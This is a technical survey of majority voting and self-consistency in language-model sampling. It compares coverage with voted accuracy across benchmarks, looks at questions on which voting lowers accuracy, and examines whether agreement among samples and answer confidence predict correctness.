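The best-known large sets of stored samples date from 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from two open Meta models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, the larger collection of competition problems that MATH-500 comes from.

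On MATH, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, or 126 of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues compared this with three ways of choosing one answer: a majority vote, the answer with the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%, or 53 of the 128 problems. Accuracy levels off beyond several hundred samples according to the paper's abstract, but at around 100 according to the main text.

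Coverage can rise far above voting accuracy when correct answers are rare. If a model gives the correct answer to a question once in 1,000 samples on average, the chance that it appears at least once is 9.5% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.99% with 10,000. The question counts toward coverage once a single sample is correct, but a vote will almost never return that answer if the model gives one particular wrong answer 5% of the time.

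AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 10,000 random guesses would include the correct answer to nearly every problem. High coverage is therefore weak evidence of ability unless the reasoning behind the correct answers is sound. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the 8B model's GSM8K solutions that matched the answer key, and more than 90% followed valid steps. For problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its samples, 11 of the 15 solutions were valid, one was not, and three were for a problem whose answer key was wrong.

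That check covers only one model and fairly easy problems. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample, reached 57% coverage with 10,000. Lucky answers could account for part of that rise.

Coverage rises slowly because the hardest problems need the most samples to produce a correct one. On a single problem with success rate *p*, the chance of having no correct sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially. Bay and Yearick show that if success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the average of this chance across problems shrinks only in proportion to *n*^(−*a*). For the 8B model on MATH, the average and spread of the success rates they measured imply that *a* is about 0.29, so halving the share of problems with no correct sample takes about eleven times as many samples. The Beta distribution predicts coverage of about 79% with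 100 samples and 94% with 10,000. The measured values were somewhat higher, so the distribution includes too many nearly impossible problems.

A system can benefit from rising coverage when it has a program that recognises correct solutions. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per problem, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56% of the problems. However, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems had unreliable test suites, which gave inconsistent results on the same code.

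A voting curve can look flat while the majority answers to some questions are still changing, either because few questions are changing or because gains on some cancel losses on others. Questions with two nearly tied answers may need tens of thousands of votes to settle, as the convergence bounds showed.

### The gap between coverage and voting

In 2026, Bay and Yearick reanalysed the pools that Brown and colleagues had released as *Monkey Business*. They also analysed a collection that Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush had published through Hugging Face. The Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct sessions described earlier come from this second collection and were sampled at a temperature of 0.8.

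| Model and benchmark | Samples per problem | One sample | Voting levels off at | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | about 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The 70B model's coverage should be very slightly below 1.00, because Brown and colleagues counted one GSM8K problem as unsolved. The answer key for that problem is wrong, and the model never gave the key's incorrect answer.

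Bay and Yearick give no voting results for Brown and colleagues' MATH pools because their extraction program could read only numbers, and many MATH answers contain mathematical expressions. For MATH-500, they used the more capable parser that had produced the dataset's labels.

They call the difference between coverage and voting accuracy the *identifiability gap*. On GSM8K, voting fails on about 17 of the 128 problems for the 8B model, although the correct answer appears in every pool. In Brown and colleagues' counts, the model's success rate was below 25% on 15 problems, where voting is most likely to fail, and above 75% on 84.

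On MATH-500, voting reached about 0.45 by 64 samples and changed little after that. That limit, the coverage of 0.88 and the 0.20 of problems that the model answered correctly more than half the time divide the 500 problems into four groups, with approximate counts:

| How often the correct answer appeared | Share | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| In more than half of the samples | 20% | 100 |
| In no more than half, but more often than any other answer | 25% | 125 |
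| At least once, but not most often | 43% | 215 |
| Never | 12% | 60 |

The second group accounts for the difference between 0.20 and 0.45. Voting gets these 125 problems right only because the wrong answers are spread across different values. These problems make up more than half of those it gets right.

The typical spread of answers makes this plausible. The median problem had about 13 effective answers, which means the squared probabilities of its answers add up to about 1/13. No answer can then have a probability above √(1/13), or about 28%. So on at least half of the problems, no answer came close to a majority, and a correct answer could win with a fairly small share.

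But in the third group, which is larger than the second, errors weren't scattered enough for the correct answer to win the vote. The group's size doesn't show why voting failed. On some of these problems, most samples may have contained the same mistake. On others, the correct answer may have been so rare that even a wrong answer with 5% of the samples beat it. Each problem of either kind adds the same amount to the gap, but the model will appear much more confident when it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time than when its most common answer has only 5% of the samples.

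### Whether another run would give a different limit

The limit of 0.45 doesn't appear to come from one unusual session, because the run-to-run correlation across the five sessions was only about 0.0007. For a problem with a 50% success rate, that corresponds to a real shift between sessions of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 points of chance variation in a session of 256 samples. A new session therefore draws from nearly the same distribution, so there is no reason to expect a higher limit. The test compares only how often answers are right, so it wouldn't detect a session that moved votes from one wrong answer to another. It also covers only one small model at one temperature.

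Changing the questions would affect measured accuracy more than redrawing the samples. Some problems are much easier than others, so repeatedly sampling the same ones gives little new information about the benchmark as a whole. For the 8B model on MATH, one sample on each of 128 random problems estimates average accuracy with a standard error of about 3.9 points. Drawing 10,000 samples on each problem reduces the error only to about 2.7 points. One sample on each of about 270 problems would be equally precise.

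The same limitation applies to the voting results. With 128 GSM8K problems, an accuracy of 0.87 has a standard error of about 3 points, so voting accuracy on the full benchmark could plausibly level off anywhere from 0.81 to 0.93. The 10,000 samples make the result precise for these 128 problems, but not for other problems of the same kind.

### Voted scores of newer models

Newer reasoning models start from higher single-sample accuracy, but voting can still help them on hard problems. In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, voting over 64 samples raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 71.0% to 86.7%. DeepSeek trained this model by rewarding correct answers. Voting also helped two early OpenAI reasoning models, raising o1-mini from 63.6% to 80.0% and o1-0912 from 74.4% to 83.3%.

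These gains are less precise than they look. The year's two AIME exams have 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and R1-Zero's voted score is one problem ahead of o1-0912's. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* raises R1-Zero's single-sample score to 77.9% but leaves the voted score at 86.7%, which reduces the gain from voting from 15.7 points to 8.8. The revision also plots votes of 16 samples during training, so its voted score may not come from 64 samples.

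A model with more errors to correct can gain more percentage points, so the next table also gives the share of single-sample errors that voting removed, calculated from the published figures.

| Model and benchmark | One sample | Vote | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 18 | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 10 | 43% |
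| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 4 | about 57% |
| o1-mini, AIME 2024 | 63.6% | 80.0% | 16.4 | 45% |
| o1-0912, AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, AIME 2024 (January 2025) | 71.0% | 86.7% | 15.7 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, AIME 2024 (revised) | 77.9% | 86.7% | 8.8 | 40% |

The 70B Llama model gained the fewest points but may have corrected the largest share of its errors. That share is approximate, because rounding matters when there are only seven points of error. The table also can't be used to rank the models, because the benchmarks differ too much in difficulty.

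When single-sample accuracy is already very high, even a perfect selection method can add little. In a small test from Mehta's single-author preprint *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 solved 98 of 100 GSM8K problems with one sample, 99 with five and 98 with 20. Voting could have gained at most two problems, too few for a test of this size to distinguish from chance.

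Mehta also tested three other recent models on the same 100 problems:

| Model | One sample | Five samples | Twenty samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 81% | 86% | 83% |

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that voting helps one leading model and harms another, although the figures point that way. Of eight comparisons between voting and a single sample, only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant (p = 0.031). If voting had no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time.

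The single-sample scores are also suspicious. GPT-5.2 scored 78%, about the same as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 77% on Brown and colleagues' sample of GSM8K, although GPT-5.2 is a far more capable model. Mehta limited each output to 1,024 tokens, and when the program found no marked answer, it took the last number in the text. A solution that was cut off could therefore count as a wrong answer. Claude's 74.3% can't be a whole number of correct answers out of 100, so some results may also be missing.

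Mehta's samples came from separate calls with the same prompt, so none of them could depend on how many others there were. This conflicts with Mehta's suggestion that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several solutions and talks itself out of correct answers. Mehta also found that answers with reasoning differed from the answer Claude gave without reasoning 27% of the time with one sample and 89% with five. These rates should be about the same, so the difference suggests a technical fault.

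Gui and colleagues' data provide firmer evidence about recent models. They analysed 80 stored samples for each of 3,600 SuperGPQA questions from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, at three levels of reasoning effort. With nine votes, accuracy was between 39.07% and 65.95%, which left much room for improvement, but going from nine votes to 17 added only 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points. Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high made a larger difference, increasing its nine-vote accuracy from 39.07% to 47.66%, though the longer reasoning took more computation per sample.

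## Questions on which the most common answer is wrong

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared a 64-sample vote with a single sample on each of the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond to measure how often voting lowers the chance of a correct answer. Two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7.

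| Model | One sample | 64 votes | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% (95% interval 49.5 to 63.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% (59.1 to 71.7) |

Bahuguna developed the hypotheses on 47 questions and fixed the tests before analysing the other 151, where voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. The registered prediction was at least 33%. The work is a single-author preprint. A workshop accepted the first version, but no reviewer saw the two later revisions, which changed several explanations and withdrew some results.

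### How most questions can lose while the average rises

Suppose a benchmark has ten questions. On six of them, the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer more often. On the other four, it gives the correct answer 50% of the time and every wrong answer less often. A single sample scores 32% on average. A vote over many samples gets the first six questions wrong and the last four right, so it scores 40%, eight points higher, even though it lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions.

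If *p* is the chance that a single sample is correct, voting over many samples lowers accuracy by *p* when the most common answer is wrong and raises it by 1 − *p* when that answer is right, compared with taking one sample. With four options, the loss is always below 50 points, because some wrong answer must be more common than the correct one. The gain can approach 75 points, because the correct answer can be the most common with little more than a quarter of the samples. The largest loss in Bahuguna's data was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

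The published averages also show the typical size of a loss. A perfect rule that chose between one sample and 64 votes on each question would score 46.2% for Qwen and 41.0% for Llama. Always voting scores 9.3 and 9.7 points lower. That gap comes entirely from the questions on which voting lowered accuracy, so those questions lost an average of about 16 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama. The questions on which voting raised accuracy gained more, an average of about 33 and 44 points.

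### What the count of losing questions measures

Bahuguna counts any loss, however small. If the model in the example were right only 1% of the time on the six hard questions, voting would lower its accuracy on each of them by one percentage point but raise its average from 20.6% to 40%. The share of questions counted as losses would still be 60%.

That share is nearly the same as the share of questions whose most common answer is wrong. Bahuguna stored exactly 64 samples per question for Llama, so a 64-sample vote uses all of them and is either right or wrong. It was wrong on 136 questions, and Bahuguna counts 130 losses. The other six questions must have had no correct samples, so voting could not do worse than a single sample. For Qwen, the most common answer was wrong on 125 questions and voting lost on 112. The registered prediction was easy to meet, because any model that gets about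 a third of a benchmark right by voting will show losses on most questions, unless it never produces the correct answer to many of them.

Random guessing would produce an even higher figure. A model that picked at random from four options would score 25% with or without voting. But in any stored set of samples, one option would be the most common by chance, and it would be wrong three times out of four, so about 75% of questions would be counted as losses. Llama's single-sample accuracy of 27.3% is close to guessing, so Bahuguna treats Qwen as the stronger evidence.

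Details of the scoring don't explain the result. When Bahuguna broke ties at random instead of alphabetically, Qwen had between 109 and 113 losing questions. Gui and colleagues also found that the treatment of invalid outputs made almost no difference on a set of samples that included these.

For someone asking a single question, voting on these questions makes an answer that was already likely to be wrong almost certain to be wrong. Skipping the vote would reduce the harm, but the answer would still be unreliable because a single sample is right less than half the time.

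### Losses compared with the greedy answer

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted changes in answers rather than in probabilities. They compared the greedy answer with a vote of five samples, using Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. They ran each model at 16-bit precision and again with its weights compressed to four bits, a common way to fit a model on a phone or laptop.

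Across the eight combinations, voting corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and replaced a correct one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. Overall, it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven combinations. In the eighth, the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, voting corrected 8 wrong answers but made 14 correct ones wrong, which lowered accuracy by three points. If corrections and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so this case could be chance. Yang and colleagues ran each combination only once.

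When voting replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the winner had at most two of the five votes in 80% to 90% of cases, and the correct answer was among the five samples but lost in 42% to 67%. Yang and colleagues take this as a reason not to expect much from drawing more samples. But two votes out of five are weak evidence of the model's most common answer. A larger vote might reverse some of these losses and confirm others, and five samples are too few to tell which.

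### Agreement as evidence that an answer is right

If the most common answer usually had weak support when it was wrong, a user could trust answers on which most samples agree. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, another single-author preprint, using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family. Ding took 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 and recorded the most common answer and its share of the votes, called the *agreement*.

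On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The last column of the next table is approximate because it is calculated from Ding's rounded figures.

| Model on GPQA-Diamond | Voted accuracy | Results with at least 80% agreement | Correct at that agreement | Correct below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | about 30% |
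| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | about 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 72% | about 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | about 35% |

In every row, answers with high agreement were right more often than the rest. But for GPT-4.1, high agreement was so common that it was weak evidence that any one answer was right, and a system that accepted every such answer would be wrong almost half the time. The correlation between agreement and a correct vote was positive in all twelve of Ding's comparisons, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally stronger on AIME, which has many more possible answers, than on four-option questions.

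The data source is weak. The samples came from 53 people in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts for an assignment and may have shared code. Nobody logged which version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore repeated one comparison with logged versions, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement among its samples than the mini model (89% against 82% on average) at equal accuracy (48%). The repeat was too small to confirm that agreement also predicts correctness less well for GPT-4.1.

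Some of the agreement may depend on where an option appears in the list. Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions and sampled again. The mini model's voted accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The mini model's most common answer was the same option across the different orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's was on 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, before and after shuffling.

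A bias against D can't by itself explain the drop in accuracy. The correct answers were evenly spread over the four letters before shuffling, and random shuffling should leave them roughly even, so the bias should lower accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. Memorization of the published order could have caused the drop, and so could chance, since the mini model's intervals before and after shuffling overlap. The test shows that a model's samples can agree on a letter even when the model has no stable preference for the answer that letter labels.

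How reliable an answer is at a given level of agreement also depends on how hard the questions are. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study of financial questions by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about nine times in ten. Zhang et al. reworded each question instead of sampling one prompt repeatedly, and 60% of the errors had at least 80% agreement across the rewordings. This figure isn't directly comparable to GPT-4.1's 48%, because it is a share of errors rather than of high-agreement answers. If nine in ten of the correct answers also had at least 80% agreement, only about 7% of high-agreement answers would be wrong.

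### Errors that nearly every sample repeats

A fixed answer distribution whose most common answer is wrong is enough to explain high agreement on wrong answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tests this on Ding's released data. For each question, it uses all runs but one to estimate the model's accuracy and how its wrong answers are distributed. It then simulates independent samples from these estimates and compares their agreement with that of the held-out run, considering only runs in which the vote was wrong.

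The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The participants used different prompts, which could explain the rest by giving each run its own answer distribution. In a controlled repeat with one fixed protocol and five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks. This supports the view that repeated samples are independent draws that tend toward the same answer. The comparison can't show whether the two sets of results differ because of the models or because of how people collected the samples.

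Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case in *Too Consistent to Detect*. As Althoubi describes their method, they drew 15 samples per question and called a wrong greedy answer a *self-consistent error* if every sample had the same meaning as that answer. These errors stayed as common or became more common as models got larger.

They then tested methods for detecting errors, including *semantic entropy*, which groups samples by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. A standard score for these methods is the AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen error as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but 0.46 on self-consistent errors.

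Much of that failure follows from the definition of semantic entropy, which is zero, its minimum, when every sample has the same meaning. A self-consistent error can therefore have the same entropy as a correct answer but never a higher one, which puts the score at or just below 0.5. Drawing more samples from the same distribution doesn't help, and a certificate of the mode would only increase confidence in the error.

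Comparing different models can expose some of these errors. Hamidieh et al., in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's samples agreed with each other, the other models disagreed more often with its wrong answers than with its right ones. A measure of uncertainty that added disagreement between models to disagreement within one worked better for deciding when to withhold an answer.

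The method misses errors that the models share. In a small test by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. If each model had chosen independently, following its own tendency to pick certain wrong options, they would have matched on about five of the 14 (38%).

### Why simple rules for deciding when to vote failed

Bahuguna tried to avoid the losses with rules that need no answer key. The agreement rule draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least six agree. Otherwise it takes the most common answer from 64 samples. The rule did not improve accuracy, scoring 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within 0.2 points of always voting, but it saved computation by using about 40 and 46 samples per question on average.

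The design of the rule explains part of this. Both branches return a majority answer, so when the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, both will usually return that answer. To avoid the loss, the rule would need a branch that returns a single sample. That branch would help only if single samples were right more often than majority votes at some level of agreement.

Bahuguna sees a deeper puzzle in how poorly agreement tracked correctness:

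| Agreement among all samples | Qwen's vote correct | Llama's vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

Bahuguna leaves open the question of why Llama was less accurate at high agreement than at low. The difference may not need an explanation, because Llama was right on 10 of the 35 high-agreement questions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 45%. The evidence that agreement is uninformative comes mainly from Llama, which was close to guessing, while Qwen's votes were clearly more accurate at high agreement.

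Althoubi proposes that the rule fails because reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. That may matter for models trained to reason at length, but it can't explain the failure here, because Bahuguna's two models were not trained that way.

The second rule drew four samples and used the average uncertainty of the tokens in a sample to decide whether to draw more. If the average was low, it returned the most common of the four answers. Otherwise, it took 64 votes. On the 151 held-out questions, the rule scored 31.84% for Qwen, compared with 31.82% for one sample and 31.79% for 64 votes. For Llama it scored 30.5%, within 0.1 points of always voting. Bahuguna had chosen the uncertainty cutoff using those same questions, which should have favoured the rule.

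This measure mostly reflects how predictable the prose is. A typical output had about 602 tokens, of which only one was the answer letter. In a subset of the samples, average uncertainty was 0.2232 over the whole text and 0.2237 without the answer, while the answer token alone averaged 0.0536. Uncertainty about the answer therefore has little effect on the average, even when it is much higher or lower than uncertainty about the wording.

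Bahuguna therefore drew new samples from Qwen and measured confidence at the answer itself, as the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next most likely letter. A difference of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. If two or more letters had similar probabilities when the model wrote its answer, the difference should be small in samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question. The median difference in those samples was at least 20.4, or odds of several hundred million to one. Bahuguna had fixed the threshold for this test in advance and ran the test once, on 69 questions left out of the exploratory analyses.

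The likely reason is that the reasoning has settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. In the marginal sharpening notation, π(*a* | *x*, *z*) is close to 0 or 1 for each reasoning text *z*, and the answers vary because the reasoning texts vary. Confidence at the last step then shows which answer the text led to, but not whether the text was sound. This is an inference, because Bahuguna measured only the end of each output. Bahuguna also didn't test a voting rule based on this measure.

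### Corrections and wide intervals

In the first version of the preprint, Bahuguna explained the failure of both rules by saying that confidence does not track correctness. Bahuguna withdrew this explanation in the second version because the token average did not measure confidence in the answer, and because confidence measured at the answer does give some information about correctness across questions.

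In the third version, Bahuguna withdrew support for a comparison based on Chen and colleagues' idea of estimating the best number of votes from a few samples. The original run left no results file. When Bahuguna repeated it with 20 random seeds, the three published verdicts held in 8, 14 and 14 of them, fewer than the 16 required in advance. According to the same list of corrections, 3 of the 50 questions set aside for exploration were also among the 151 held out for testing. The counts of losing questions did not change.

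A planned repeat of the answer-confidence test on a second model also failed, because about 29% of the outputs hit the length limit. Bahuguna chose not to score the outputs that finished, since they were probably not typical, so the result on answer confidence comes only from Qwen.

The tests of the agreement rule were also much less precise than their "pass" verdicts imply. Bahuguna had predicted that the rule would achieve at most 10% of the possible improvement over always voting, and the estimates were 0.8% for Qwen and −1.6% for Llama. The registered test used only these estimates. But the 95% intervals ran from −89% to 68% for Qwen and from −93% to 74% for Llama, so the rule could still be considerably better or worse than always voting.

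### Ranking questions and choosing between answers

A signal can help identify which questions a model has probably answered correctly and still be useless for choosing between its answers to one question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 90 of 100 samples and a hard one in 10 of 100. On the easy question 90% of samples have high confidence, and on the hard one 60% do, with no difference between right and wrong samples within either question. Pooled over both questions, 87% of the correct samples have high confidence, compared with 63% of the wrong ones, but only because most of the correct samples come from the easy question. Choosing the high-confidence samples on either question would not make a correct answer more likely.

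Bahuguna measured Qwen's confidence at the answer letter. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had a difference above 10, a gap of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Between correct and wrong samples on the same question, the gap was −1.4 points (−5.0 to 2.2), which is indistinguishable from zero. Only the second comparison is relevant to voting, because voting chooses among answers to the same question.

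There is a fairly strong case for using agreement to rank questions by how likely the model's answer is to be correct. Althoubi sampled two Qwen3 models eight times per question, with their reasoning mode on and off. The AUROC of agreement, which is the chance that a correct answer has more agreement than a wrong one, was 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* reports an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 in Ding's GPT-4.1 data.

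Lucky guesses lower these scores on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi's clearest example is Gemma-3-12B, which was right 38.6% of the time on GPQA-Diamond. If it could solve some questions and picked evenly among four options on the rest, it solved 18.1% and got another 20.5% right by chance. More than half of its correct answers would then be luck, and no signal from the model could separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Under this assumption, even a signal that perfectly identified the solved questions would score only about 0.735, so the observed 0.605 is less poor than it looks. The calculation leaves out confident wrong answers, which are the more serious problem in Ding's data.

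Agreement among samples can help with decisions about a whole question, such as whether a person should check the answer or whether further samples are unlikely to change the vote. In a simulation on Ding's stored samples, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no change in accuracy. Sending low-agreement questions from a cheaper GPT-4.1 model to a more expensive one worked less well. This reached at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for always using GPT-4.1 mini, because the most expensive model was no more accurate on these questions.

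Yang and colleagues used a model's confidence in its greedy answer to decide whether to vote. Their rule skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of voting's accuracy, though the lower ends of the intervals were between 76% and 86%. This was a modest achievement for the Qwen models, whose greedy answers alone had 95% and 97% of voting's accuracy, but a larger one for the Gemma models, whose greedy answers had only 83% and 85%.

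Identifying a better answer than the most common one requires information that the vote count doesn't contain. Ranking answers by agreement gives the same order as ranking them by votes, so low agreement can be a reason to doubt the winner but can't show which answer is better. Bahuguna cites a possible source from Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut reasoning texts short and had the model finish them again. The model reached the same answer again more often when the original text had led to a correct answer than when it had led to a wrong one. This held in all 20 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, with an AUROC within single questions of 0.54 to 0.80.

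Any method that replaces the voted answer can also introduce errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a replacement a *rescue* if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one and a *regression* if it does the opposite. A method with 30 rescues and 20 regressions has the same net gain as one with 10 rescues and no regressions, but it makes 20 correct answers wrong. When the replacement answers came from running programs, different agreement thresholds gave similar gains in accuracy but different numbers of regressions.

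## Experiments that change the answer distribution before the vote

Anything that changes how often a model gives each answer can improve or worsen the vote. Researchers have tested this by switching reasoning on and off, favouring likelier texts, varying the temperature and counting some samples more than others, while keeping the questions and the model's weights fixed.

### Reasoning and coinciding errors

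Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a prompt setting that turns lengthy reasoning on or off without changing the weights, so researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model usually can't do this, because the two also differ in training data and size. In a September 2026 preprint, Althoubi sampled Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B eight times per question in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6. The 1,171 questions came from MATH-500, AIME, AMC (another mathematics competition), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions from many subjects).

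The measure was the chance that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. If *n* samples are wrong and *n_a* of them give the wrong answer *a*, that chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong. Three of them give one answer, two give another, and one gives a third. Of the 30 ordered pairs of wrong samples, 6 + 2 = 8 match, so *C* is 8/30, or about 0.27. The next table gives the average *C* over all questions with at least two wrong samples.

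| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. Ten independent comparisons would all rise by luck about once in 1,000 tries, but these ten aren't independent, because both models belong to one family and answered the same questions. Only six of the comparisons have 95% intervals that exclude zero. Althoubi therefore relies on the consistent rise in both models across all five benchmarks.

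Althoubi also reports that Qwen3-8B gave 522 distinct answers on MATH-500 without reasoning and 339 with it. That drop is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to produce a new wrong answer. Based on the published accuracies, about 620 of the 4,000 samples were wrong without reasoning and about 170 with it.

Reasoning also changes which questions enter the average. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B made at least two errors on 117 questions without reasoning but on only 25 with it, and those 25 may be unusual. Althoubi repeated the comparison on only the questions where both modes made at least two errors. For the 8B model on MATH-500, this left 21 questions, and the chance of a match rose from 0.374 to 0.457 with reasoning. It rose in all nine comparisons that had at least ten such questions, by a median of 0.124. Only three of the nine intervals in the published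 table exclude zero, so the result also depends on all nine changes being increases.

The pattern was less clear in four other open models. On MATH-500, all the reasoning models scored above 0.45 and all the others scored below it, as Althoubi had predicted in writing. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the two groups' scores overlapped.

### Why voting did not clearly suffer

A higher *C* doesn't necessarily make voting less useful, because *C* measures how often the wrong samples agree and ignores how many there are. On the question with six wrong samples, split three, two and one, *C* would rise from 0.27 to 1 if reasoning corrected the two smaller groups and left the group of three. The leading wrong answer would still have three votes, but the correct answer would go from two votes to five and win. Reasoning may work partly in this way, correcting slips that lead to scattered answers but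 not misunderstandings that lead to the same answer repeatedly, though Althoubi's data don't test that explanation.

Reasoning left fewer questions on which the vote could depend on how the wrong answers were spread. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the usable samples were correct. Their share fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it, averaged over the ten comparisons. For the 8B model, the share dropped from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA-Diamond.

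An earlier version of the preprint claimed that voting helped three times as much without reasoning. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added an average of 3.5 points for the four models without reasoning and 1.1 points for the four with it. Althoubi withdrew the claim because the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, so their accuracy had much less room to rise. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors. On the other four benchmarks combined, it removed 16.3% of the errors with reasoning and 9.1% without.

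A more direct test uses only questions on which one to three of the eight samples were correct. The correct answer can win on these questions only if the wrong samples are split among different answers. It won on 9.8% of them for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, which is consistent with reasoning models' wrong samples agreeing more often. However, each reasoning model had only 47 to 107 such questions, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The two groups may also differ in how many of these questions had one, two or three correct samples.

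On MATH-500, reasoning improved accuracy more than voting did. Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% with one reasoning sample, using about 5,250 tokens on average, and 89.4% with a vote over eight samples without reasoning, using about 9,600. The 32B model scored 95.8% with one reasoning sample and 89.8% with the eight-sample vote, which again used more tokens in total.

### Power sampling before a vote

Power sampling draws whole texts with probability proportional to the model's own probability raised to a power above one, which makes likely texts even more likely. It can also change which answer wins a vote. In the earlier example, three texts with probability 0.2 each end in A, and one with probability 0.3 ends in B. At power 4, each A text has a weight of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.0048 for all three, while the B text has a weight of 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. B now has about 63% of the probability and wins, although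 A was originally twice as likely. B wins at any power above about 2.7.

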